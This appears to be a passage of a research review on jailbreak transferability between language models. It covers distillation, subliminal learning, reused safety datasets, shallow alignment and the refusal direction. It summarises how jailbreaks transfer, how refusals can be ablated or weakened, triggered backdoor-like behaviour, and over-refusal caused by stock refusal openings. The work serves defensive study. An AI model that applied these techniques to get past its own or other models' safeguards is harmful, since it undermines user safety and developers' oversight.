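Angell and colleagues then applied 33 existing jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 adversarial inputs. They ran these on 20 open models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, and sampled ten answers to each input, about two million in all. A judge model scored the answers. The mean of the ten scores measured each jailbreak's strength on a model, and the highest score measured its success.

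Twenty models make 380 ordered pairs, since transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A. For each pair, the researchers could take the jailbreaks that were strong on the source model and see how well they did on the target:

transfer(A → B) = average success on B of the jailbreaks whose strength on A is at least τ

Here τ is a threshold that ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 in the later experiments. This is a generous measure of transfer, because only the most harmful of the ten answers from B counts. The ten scores often differed widely, and for nearly one prompt in five they ranged from 0 to 1, so someone who replays an old jailbreak only once on a new model could easily miss that it still works.

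The similarity of the two models and the jailbreak's strength on the source model both predicted transfer. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but jailbreaks also transferred well between some dissimilar models, so low similarity did not guarantee safety. Angell called the overall correlation loose and found it tighter among models with at least 14 billion weights.

The conference version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) reports that jailbreaks that use a persona transferred far more often than those that use a cipher. Angell and colleagues think that natural-language attacks exploit representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Part of the difference may be that some models can't decode the ciphers, as GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't with Base64.

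As expected, models from the same family had more similar internal representations than models from different families. But models in a family also tend to share training data, and some learned from the outputs of others. Either could make the same jailbreak work on both models and also make their representations similar, without one causing the other.

### Making one model more like another

To get closer to a causal test, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity themselves. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained the smaller model in each pair, the student, on the larger model's answers to exclusively harmless prompts. Because such training tends to weaken a model's refusals, they also included 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests.

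Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. The largest gain came from training a 14-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model on the largest Gemma 2 model, which raised similarity from 0.28 to 0.42. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Jailbreaks also transferred more often, both those in the fixed set and new ones that the researchers optimised against the student. The gains were small for the smallest pair, but for the larger pairs the new jailbreaks transferred at least about 50% more often than before.

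The researchers developed all these attacks on the student and used them on the teacher. They had in mind an attacker who trains an open model to imitate a closed one, then uses the open model to develop attacks on the closed one. If a developer trained a new version of a model on the old version's answers, the old version would be the teacher, and attacks carried over to the new version would transfer from teacher to student. This experiment didn't measure transfer in that direction.

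Transfer was measured from student to teacher, and training changed only the student. Each fixed jailbreak therefore worked just as well on the teacher afterwards as before, and the average transfer rate could rise only because a different set of jailbreaks now worked on the student. For example, a well-known role-play jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 on the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model but was weak against its teacher, Llama 3.1. After training, it was much weaker against the student too, so it no longer counted among the strong jailbreaks that failed to transfer, and the transfer rate went up. The student's weaknesses now better predicted the teacher's. The results for newly optimised jailbreaks are stronger evidence, because the attacks themselves became more effective against an unchanged teacher.

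Angell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that greater similarity "causally" increases transfer, but wrote "systematically" in the conference version. The second word fits the evidence better because training on another model's answers changes a model's style and refusal habits as well as the measured similarity, and any of these might affect transfer. The experiment covered only three pairs of models, with one pass through the data and one group of training settings. In the pair closest to a real succession, a small Llama 3 model trained on a larger one's answers, the similarity hardly changed, so the researchers could barely test its effect on transfer.

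### Predicting weakness from behaviour

Measuring representations requires access to a model's weights, which rules out most commercial models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compared models by their answers instead. They sent up to 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers. A separate text-embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content had similar numbers. The distance between two models is then the typical distance between their answers to the same prompts:

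distance(A, B) = √(average over prompts of ‖answer of A − answer of B‖²)

The researchers used these distances to build an eight-dimensional map with one point per model, and called the arrangement of the points a behavioural geometry. To predict how often jailbreaks would work on a new model, they sent it a few prompts, placed it on the map and looked at the known success rates of nearby models. They tested this on the 79 models with complete data, repeatedly hiding the success rates of 29 and predicting them from the other 50.

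Combining the map with the new model's results on five prompts predicted its attack success rate better than the average for other models from the same provider did. With ten prompts, the combined prediction was good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models, scoring 0.84 on a scale where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking 1. The map contributed most when prompts were scarce. The model's own results received 17% of the weight in the combined prediction with one prompt and 84% with 50, at which point a tester could learn nearly as much by just counting successful attacks.

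Harmless prompts worked about as well for drawing the map as a typical category of harmful ones. This agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that similarity on harmless prompts is informative about jailbreaks. The main judge counted almost any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. However, a stricter judge model ranked the models in nearly the same order, and the main findings held under both judges.

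Defences also carried over better between models that behaved alike. Helm and colleagues placed an example of a refused request before each prompt, choosing the example that worked best on one model and trying it on others. An example chosen on the nearest model on the map lowered the success rate by 32.7 percentage points, compared with 28.6 for one chosen on a model by the same provider. Under the stricter judge, the advantage shrank to 0.9 points. The defence also cut compliance with harmless prompts from 73% to 41% on the models for which the researchers had chosen the examples.

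The provider's average success rate is a weak baseline for testing the map on successive versions. Several providers had only one model in the collection, so the researchers had to use the average for all models instead. A developer preparing a new release would be more interested in whether the map beats the previous version's own success rate, but the study doesn't compare versions pair by pair.

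One result shows that a model's predecessor isn't always the model nearest to it. When the researchers sorted the 82 models into three clusters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was in a group of three with models from Inflection and Z.ai, while its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in a different cluster. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly returned short content-filter messages instead of explained refusals, so the distance between the two Claude models may reflect a change of filter more than a change in the model. A map based on the models' answers can't distinguish between these causes. It also predicts only how often attacks succeed, and two models with the same success rate may fail on entirely different prompts.

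### Successors that resist old attacks

At Angell's talk, a listener proposed the same Llama model before and after refusal training as a counterexample. The two versions would represent harmless prompts almost identically, but only the later version would refuse harmful requests. Angell accepted that one could construct such cases, but replied that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for comparison, which makes a correlation found with them more impressive.

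That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the counterexample is close to what happens when a developer patches a model. The new version keeps nearly all the old weights, and extra safety training makes it refuse requests it used to answer. All of the 20 models Angell and colleagues studied had already had safety training. Their finding that similar models never showed weak transfer therefore applies to pairs of finished assistants, and is weak evidence of how much a targeted fix can change.

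Their own distillation experiment includes such a case. The Qwen student started from the original Qwen's weights and, after one short round of training, resisted a role-play jailbreak that had almost always worked on the original. The training data included refusals of plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks. When the researchers left the refusals out, training broke the model's safeguards instead. So a fairly small amount of further training can remove a weakness from a descendant or add new ones, depending on the training data. Angell reported the improvement for only this one jailbreak and warned against drawing large conclusions from it.

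Mitra's finding that stored attacks rarely worked on other Gemma generations is harder to reconcile with the idea that similarity carries weaknesses forward. Successive generations may be less similar internally than their shared name suggests. Mitra's search also fitted each attack to one model, sometimes with an encoding, whereas Angell and colleagues mostly used ready-made jailbreaks, of which the persona type transferred best. Angell and colleagues also counted the best of ten answers, which finds more transfer than a stricter measure would. These differences might explain the low rates on Gemma even if similarity does carry weaknesses forward, but neither study shows that they do.

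DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the opposite case, because it has new weights but shares a weakness with an earlier model. This is consistent with the idea that separately trained models can develop similar representations. It is equally consistent with DeepSeek having largely repeated its post-training, or with the jailbreak being strong enough to work on many unrelated models. Trying the same prompt on other developers' models would help test the last explanation, and comparing the representations of V3.2 and V4-Pro, which both have public weights, would help test the first.

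Shared weights are a good reason to expect old attacks to work on a point release, unless the developer has changed how the model refuses. For a new generation, that expectation depends on how similar the models' internal representations are, which someone would have to measure. Angell and colleagues tested several successive releases, such as the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3, but they grouped the model pairs by family, not by order of release. When asked at a talk whether later models in a family had defences that stopped the jailbreaks, Angell answered that most jailbreaks failed anyway and that all the models had safety training. Researchers could answer the question more fully by using the study's two million scored answers to count how many of the jailbreaks that beat each older model also beat its successor.

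## What distillation passes on and what it does not

A developer can give a new model fresh weights and still distil it from an older one, with the older model as teacher and the new one as student. In experiments, students copy some of the teacher's safeguards and some of the gaps in them. Students can also lose safeguards they had before distillation.

### How teachers enter a model line

The best-documented use of distillation is to make small models from large ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this as routine among leading developers, who distil their own models to offer customers cheaper versions. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) lists some open examples: DeepSeek trained small Qwen and Llama models on reasoning data from its R1 model, and the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma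 3 used distillation to improve the smaller models in those families. In such cases a weakness would usually spread to a smaller model of the same generation rather than to a later generation.

A weakness can pass to a newer model if an older one writes example answers for it or grades its answers during reinforcement learning. Developers disclose much less about this. DeepSeek reported using distillation in V4's post-training, but Anthropic's statement doesn't name any of the Claude models that learned from others. A weakness could also pass between companies when one developer trains on a rival's outputs.

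### What the student gets to see

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Text-only distillation shows the student only the teacher's picks, while the richer kind shows it all the probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training minimises one of these two losses at each position:

text only: −log q(v), where v is the token the teacher picked

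full probabilities: −Σ p(v) log q(v), summed over all tokens v

Averaged over unlimited samples, training on sampled answers is equivalent to training on full probabilities, but real training sets are finite and miss rare tokens. Suppose the detective chatbot, when asked who did it, starts to refuse 999 times in 1,000 and gives the name once. If a student trains on 200 sampled answers to that question, there is an 82% chance that none of them contains the leak. If it trains on full probabilities, its training data includes the 0.1% chance of a leak every time the question comes up.

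In a third method, on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher only supplies probabilities for the student's tokens. A developer can use any of these methods on its own models, but outsiders who pay for access to a closed model usually get only text.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared all three in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to give harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, and used each copy as a teacher for the original model. The distillation prompts were harmless. For the two methods that use the teacher's text, they also had a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, remove any misaligned answers. They then used the same judge to measure how often each model's answers were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

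| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% |
| Teacher | 83.3% |
| Student, text only | 57.6% |
| Student, on-policy | 67.2% |
| Student, full probabilities | 71.5% |

When the prompts were mathematics problems, the students' rates were only about 25–32%, even though there were six times as many examples. Good behaviour also passed from teacher to student. When Askin and colleagues trained misaligned students with an aligned teacher, all three methods brought misalignment back close to its original level. The tests measured bad advice rather than jailbreaks, and every student had started from the same weights as its teacher.

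### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Harmless text can make a student misaligned through an effect that Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes how the researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tune a student on those answers and ask it about cats. In the best-known version, the answers are only sequences of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen 2.5 model. Students picked up misalignment in the same way, from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or written reasoning.

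Cloud and colleagues found that this worked when teacher and student started from the same model. A simplified version of their explanation takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's training changed the shared starting weights by a small amount d. On any input, this shifts the teacher's output by about J·d, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's then changes the student's weights by

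step = η Jᵀ(J·d)

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

d · step = η‖J·d‖² ≥ 0

So the student's weights move towards the teacher's, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the input was about. This isn't guaranteed for a student with different starting weights, because the change d may have a quite different effect in its network.

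The signal seems to be in only a few tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced it to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly stopped the transfer.

A successor pretrained from scratch doesn't share its predecessor's starting weights, so it matters whether subliminal learning strictly requires shared weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it doesn't. They gave small Pythia models a favourite animal, trained students on numbers those models generated, and counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did. With the same starting model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median rise in preference of 35.3 percentage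 points. When the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of only 0.8 points.

By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. For example, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a dog-loving OLMo teacher chose dogs 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1% before training. Both results could be right, since Tang and colleagues were looking for rare successes across many runs, and their strongest successes between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language. But with on-policy distillation, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a starting model. Fresh weights therefore give some protection against subliminal transfer through text, but perhaps not when the student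 learns from the teacher's probabilities.

Ordinary prose can carry traits between model families more easily than numbers can. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen3 model, one more willing to risk harming people to get a job done and one less willing. They had both versions answer science and reasoning questions, trained student models on each version's correct answers, and tested the students on ManagerBench, where a business goal conflicts with human safety. A student from IBM's Granite family avoided harm 51.5% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the reckless one. The effect was weaker with a Mistral teacher and nearly vanished for the Granite student.

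Later safety training didn't erase the teacher's influence. After DPO, the Granite student of the reckless teacher avoided harm 65.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a student of the unmodified teacher. Tang and Yen found no consistent difference in how often the students complied with harmful requests, but the experiment was a weak test of whether refusals transfer because the teachers hardly differed on that either. On HarmBench, for example, the cautious teacher complied 5.0% of the time and the reckless teacher 5.5%.

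### How much lost safety a student inherits

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested refusals directly. They took a Llama 2 and a Qwen 2.5 chat model, each with about 7 billion weights, and weakened their refusals by altering their internal representations at several strengths. The weakened models answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on each set of answers. A control student trained on the unaltered model's answers to the same prompts. The researchers then gave every model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and computed a transfer ratio:

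τ = (student's ASR − control student's ASR) ÷ (weakened teacher's ASR − original teacher's ASR)

A ratio of 0 means the student inherited none of the damage, and 1 means it inherited all of it. For the most strongly altered Qwen teacher, τ = (60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61.

| Strength of alteration | None | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 teacher, ASR | 1% | 14% | 45% | 94% | 97% |
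| Llama 2 student, ASR | 2% | 1% | 5% | 25% | 33% |
| Llama 2, τ | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 2.5 teacher, ASR | 4% | 23% | 59% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 student, ASR | 6% | 12% | 25% | 41% | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5, τ | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

The Llama student inherited almost no damage until its teacher complied with nearly every harmful request, whereas the Qwen student inherited about a third of the damage even when its teacher was altered only mildly. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's original safety training was stronger, but they didn't test this. They also didn't alter the models in random directions for comparison, so some of the loss may come from disturbing the teacher at all. At the highest strength, 19% of the Llama teacher's answers were degenerate, which makes the share of damage its student inherited at that strength less reliable.

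A released model would normally be a much safer teacher than these. König and colleagues measured only one round of distillation, so their results don't show whether damage builds up over several. If the ratio stayed at 0.61 and training added no new damage, three rounds would leave 0.61³, or 23%, of the original damage. The inherited damage would therefore fade with each generation unless each round of training added more.

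Such damage can be large, even when the teacher is safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger safety-trained models into smaller ones on harmless instructions. The smaller models learned from the larger models' full output probabilities as well as the dataset's own answers. Attack success on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for a small Llama 3.2 model. A small Gemma 2 model went from 16.0% to 51.4% on SORRY-Bench.

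Fine-tuning on the dataset's answers alone raised the rate to 53.2%, so the Gemma teacher wasn't needed for the increase. For Llama, the rate reached only 22.5% with fine-tuning alone, so distillation seemed to add something. König's control students hardly changed, probably because they were learning from answers much like their own.

The format of the training prompts also mattered. When Budathoki and colleagues removed the markers that show whose turn it is in a chat, Gemma's rate after distillation was only 19.2%, but the model also improved less at following instructions. Using the markers for the student alone gave 18.3%, so the large increase seems to require them for both teacher and student, although the researchers think the student's format matters most.

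### Why behaviour under attack often gets lost

Mansurov and colleagues compared a general change in a teacher's behaviour with one that appears only in special circumstances. To test the conditional kind, they trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as a particular number, and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of triggered requests. Students that learned from the teachers' text, on prompts without the full trigger, refused only 1.7% on average, compared with 2.2% for models that had received no such training. Students that learned from the teachers' output probabilities refused 20.5% on average and 85.5% in the highest case. The trigger in that case was made of common words, so the student had probably seen parts of it during training.

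The general change, knowledge of a benchmark, did pass through text. The smallest Qwen student scored 56.3% on ARC-Challenge, a science test, after learning from number sequences written by a teacher that had studied the test's training questions. It scored 47.4% when the teacher hadn't studied them. On GPQA Diamond, a harder test, the same comparison gave 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Most of these results come from a single training run, and test knowledge isn't a safety trait. But the contrast with the trigger is large, and it would make sense if a general change leaves traces in many answers while a triggered one leaves almost none in ordinary text.

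A weakness to jailbreaks resembles the trigger, because the model behaves safely on nearly every input and unsafely on a few unusual ones. Suppose the publisher trains a small detective chatbot on 10,000 conversations with the large one. In 300 of them, a reader asks who the murderer is and gets a polite refusal, and nobody asks for the village newspaper. If two versions of the large chatbot answered all 10,000 conversations identically, they would produce the same training data and therefore the same student, even if only one of them could be jailbroken by the newspaper prompt. The student can learn from the 300 examples to refuse the plain question, but it can't learn how its teacher would respond to the newspaper prompt. The student's own response to that prompt depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises from the refusals.

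The same argument applies to fixes. If the developer has trained the large chatbot to refuse the newspaper prompt, distillation on ordinary conversations may not transfer that fix, and users of the small version can get the name again. The small version would be vulnerable because it hadn't learned the fix, but to a tester it would look as though it had learned the weakness from the large chatbot. Adding attacked prompts to the distillation data should help, provided that the large chatbot handles them well.

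Real teachers complicate this, because two versions that differ under attack will probably also differ slightly elsewhere. A student can pick up these slight differences through subliminal learning, especially when it shares a starting model with the teacher, and the teacher's full output probabilities reveal more of them. In the distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues, training on harmless answers made jailbreaks transfer more often between student and teacher, which is another reason not to assume that harmless data has no effect on behaviour under attack.

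### Copying a safe model's refusals

If the problem is that students see too few attacks, one remedy is to train them on a safe model's answers to many. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 prompts that they describe as jailbreaks, in ten languages, and trained three open models on the text of the answers because OpenAI doesn't expose o1-mini's probabilities. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge.

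| Model | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

All three students gave more unsafe answers than before distillation, even though only 3.1% of the teacher's answers were unsafe. The increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared across repeated runs, but Llama's wasn't statistically significant. Six of the ten test languages weren't in the training data. This may explain some of the failure, but not all, since Llama improved slightly in three of those six (Italian, Swahili and Javanese).

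The kind of refusal also mattered. Zhang and colleagues used another model to classify o1-mini's answers, and it labeled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as boundary cases. Boundary cases are safe answers that engage with a sensitive subject, for example by discussing controversial history or steering a role play away from harm. A student model trained on such answers may learn to engage without learning where to stop. Training on the simple refusals alone made Llama and Qwen safer than before and reduced Gemma's loss of safety. The simple set was also smaller, so some of the improvement may come from less training.

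These results fit the idea that a short refusal is easy to copy, while the judgement behind a response to a difficult request is hard to infer from the answer alone. They also show that attacked examples alone aren't enough. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the students also lost some of their earlier safety training. The students' scores on school mathematics problems fell by 5 to 8 percentage points after training on the full set.

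### Training on a rival's model

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and using software tools. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which would let DeepSeek use Claude's judgements to train a model through reinforcement learning.

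OpenAI made similar accusations. Just Security reports that the company told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs. In September, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of widespread distillation.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint US advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies and names particular models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Some of its details can't be right, since it dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025 but lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers, which came out in August and September 2025.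 *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use.

Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It has an interest in saying so and gives no measurements, but the experiments make the claim plausible. A rival that collects answers about code sees few refusals and hardly any attacks, and it doesn't get the filters that run outside the model. For the same reason, the rival's model would probably not inherit a particular gap in Claude's safeguards. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and a model distilled from it, that alone is weak evidence that the flaw came from Claude, because both developers may have trained refusals in similar ways.

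## Reused safety data and training recipes

A safety recipe consists of the prompts, model answers, objectives and order of steps that a developer uses to train refusals. Building a recipe takes much more work than rerunning it, so a model with entirely new weights may learn to refuse from the same examples as its predecessor. If those examples leave a gap, the new model will probably have it too.

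### From Tülu 3 to Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI has published enough to trace one recipe through three releases. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. About 12% of the 939,344 prompts used for supervised fine-tuning came from three safety datasets. CoCoNot contains requests a model should decline, because they are dangerous or because it can't answer them, and similar requests it should answer. WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), contains both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. WildGuardMix, from *WildGuard* (2024), combines synthetic prompts with real chatbot conversations and examples written by people. Where the original answers came from a weaker model, as in WildGuardMix, the institute replaced them with new ones from GPT-4o.

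Leaving out all three datasets lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six safety tests from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills hardly changed. The developers kept some tests aside until development was over for every other skill, but not for safety. The high safety scores may therefore partly reflect choices that suited those six tests.

The next model family, OLMo 2, used almost the same mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports 939,104 prompts for two of the models, 240 fewer than Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 mix includes exactly 240 hard-coded examples with handwritten answers, so the institute probably removed those and left the safety data unchanged. For the other two models, it also filtered out prompts that mention a date cutoff and some unreliable mathematics answers, neither of which has much to do with safety.

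Olmo 3 came out about a year and a half after the two larger safety datasets, but its safety prompts for supervised fine-tuning still came from the same three sources:

| Dataset | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Instruct | Olmo 3 Think (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,957 | 10,227 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 49,373 | 38,315 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 49,965 | 41,100 |

Instruct is the ordinary chat version, and Think writes out its reasoning before it answers. Ettinger and colleagues list no new safety dataset for either, but they did change the answers. For Think, they used DeepSeek's R1 model to write new reasoning and replies to the old safety prompts. For Instruct, they replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, though it isn't clear whether they also replaced the refusals written by GPT-4o. Instruct also started from the fine-tuned Think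 model, so it was trained on most of the safety prompts twice, with different answers.

Models trained on the reused prompts still differed in safety. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7-billion-weight Think model scored 65.8 on safety and the Instruct model 89.5. R1's answers may be part of the reason, but the two models also differ in their other training data and in whether they reason before answering. When the institute ran the same tests on both generations, the smaller Instruct model's score fell from its OLMo 2 predecessor's 91.1 to 87.6, while the larger one's rose from 84.2 to 89.5.

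The reused prompts determine which harmful requests and attacks the model sees during safety training. A technique invented after mid-2024 isn't in WildJailbreak, so Olmo 3 could resist it only by generalising from older ones. Other developers use the same datasets. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which describes language models for Egyptian Arabic, lists CoCoNot and WildJailbreak in their training mix. A jailbreak that works on models from two unrelated organisations may therefore exploit a gap in a dataset they both trained on.

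### What closed developers disclose

In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and found no released post-training data for any of them. Developers mostly disclose only general information. For example, the Gemini 3.7 Flash card refers readers to the previous version for training data, and DeepSeek says V4's post-training largely mirrored that of V3.2. If the same jailbreak works on two generations of a closed model, outsiders have reason to suspect a reused recipe, but they can't check whether both models learned from examples that didn't cover the attack.

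### One recipe on several base models

If the publisher of the detective chatbot buys a better base model but trains it on the original file of refusals, the new chatbot will probably give away the name when asked for a newspaper front page or a crossword, because the file still contains neither. This is mismatched generalisation again, because the publisher has copied the narrow safety training from one generation to the next.

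The institute's own results show how similar the outcome can be when a recipe moves to new weights. The Tülu 3 models began as Llama 3.1 and the OLMo 2 models as the institute's own base models, yet their average safety scores followed much the same course:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
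| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

All six models scored between 93 and 95 on safety after fine-tuning, then scored lower after each later stage. The largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion weights, is an exception, starting at 87.7 and ending at 86.7. To build OLMo 2's preference pairs, the institute had GPT-4o rate answers for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions, but not for harm. That omission may help to explain the falling scores. But similar averages don't show that any particular weakness was reproduced.

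In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) reproduced a specific flaw by fine-tuning four base models from different developers on the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. In one version of the safety examples, each refusal began with a stock apology sentence and then explained what was wrong with the request. A second version kept only the explanation. A larger Llama model judged the models' answers.

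With the stock sentence, Llama 3.1 answered only 39% of the XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. It wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, for example. Without the sentence, it answered 71%. Mistral answered 49% with the sentence and 75% without it, and the other two models showed the same trend. Resistance to jailbreaks hardly changed. Across four benchmarks, Llama gave harmful answers 21% of the time with the sentence and 20% without it, while Mistral did so 16% and 15% of the time.

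Kim and Kim argue that the stock sentence teaches a model to associate refusal with alarming words instead of harmful intentions. This flaw is over-refusal, not a jailbreak, and the safety dataset was tiny. But the four models were pretrained separately, and the same few sentences in the training data gave them all the same flaw.

### Shallow alignment

An older explanation of why jailbreaks work also involves stock openings. In 2024, Qi and colleagues argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's output, a weakness they called shallow alignment. Even a base model is likely to continue with a refusal once a reply begins with an apology, so training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. If an attacker gets the reply to begin some other way, the rest may be almost as unsafe as it would have been before safety training. This fits the finding by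 Wei and colleagues that GPT-4 complied more often when told to begin in an eager tone.

A natural remedy is to train a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested this on five models against six kinds of jailbreak, with the HarmBench judge model scoring the answers. The average attack success rate fell to between 2.2% and 9.0% on four of the models, but only from 47.5% to 39.6% on the larger Gemma 2 model. The training also made some models much too cautious. Llama 3 answered 98% of harmless XSTest questions before the training and 26% after it.

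*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reviews studies that looked for the same shallowness inside the network. One traced the safety behaviour of Llama models to 50 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Another attributed over 90% of the causal effect to about 5% of neurons, and a third found that interfering with a single neuron was enough to get past the safeguards. So refusal may depend on a few parts of the network as well as on a few opening tokens.

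### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues gave the best-known description of this concentration in 2024. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through a model, recorded its activations (the internal numbers at a given layer) and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

The result is a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in the model's internal space. In many models, removing the part of every activation along this direction makes the model answer requests it would have refused, and adding the direction makes it refuse harmless ones. Doing this directly requires access to the weights. But Coalson and Hong found that the six jailbreaks they tested, some of which need only text, also weakened the activation along this direction by up to 83%.

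In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) looked for the origin of the refusal direction in the smallest OLMo 2 model, which learned its refusals from the Tülu 3 data. Copies of the model from each stage of training are public, so Labunets could measure the direction in each one with 60 harmful prompts. The base model refused little, and removing the direction made almost no difference. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly everything, and removing the direction stopped some of the refusals. In later copies the direction pointed almost the same way, but removing it had a much larger effect. The copies differ in data and objectives as well as stage, so Labunets doesn't attribute the change to any one stage.

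Labunets's explanation again starts with how refusals begin. If most of the training refusals open with the same token, each example pushes the network's activations in a similar direction. One can measure how concentrated these pushes are with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that matter. For the list of first tokens in the training refusals, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 ÷ share of refusals that begin with the most common first token

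If 90 of 100 refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. If ten openings are equally common, it is 10. Labunets measured stable ranks of only about 1 to 3 inside the model for refusals of 60 prompts.

To test whether more varied openings would help, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Each copy trained until it refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the refusals had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction undid fewer of them. The experiment covered only one small model and harmless questions, and Labunets doesn't think variety alone would be a complete defence. Editing the data may not fix the problem either, because the refusals in WildJailbreak already have more varied openings than those the finished model writes.

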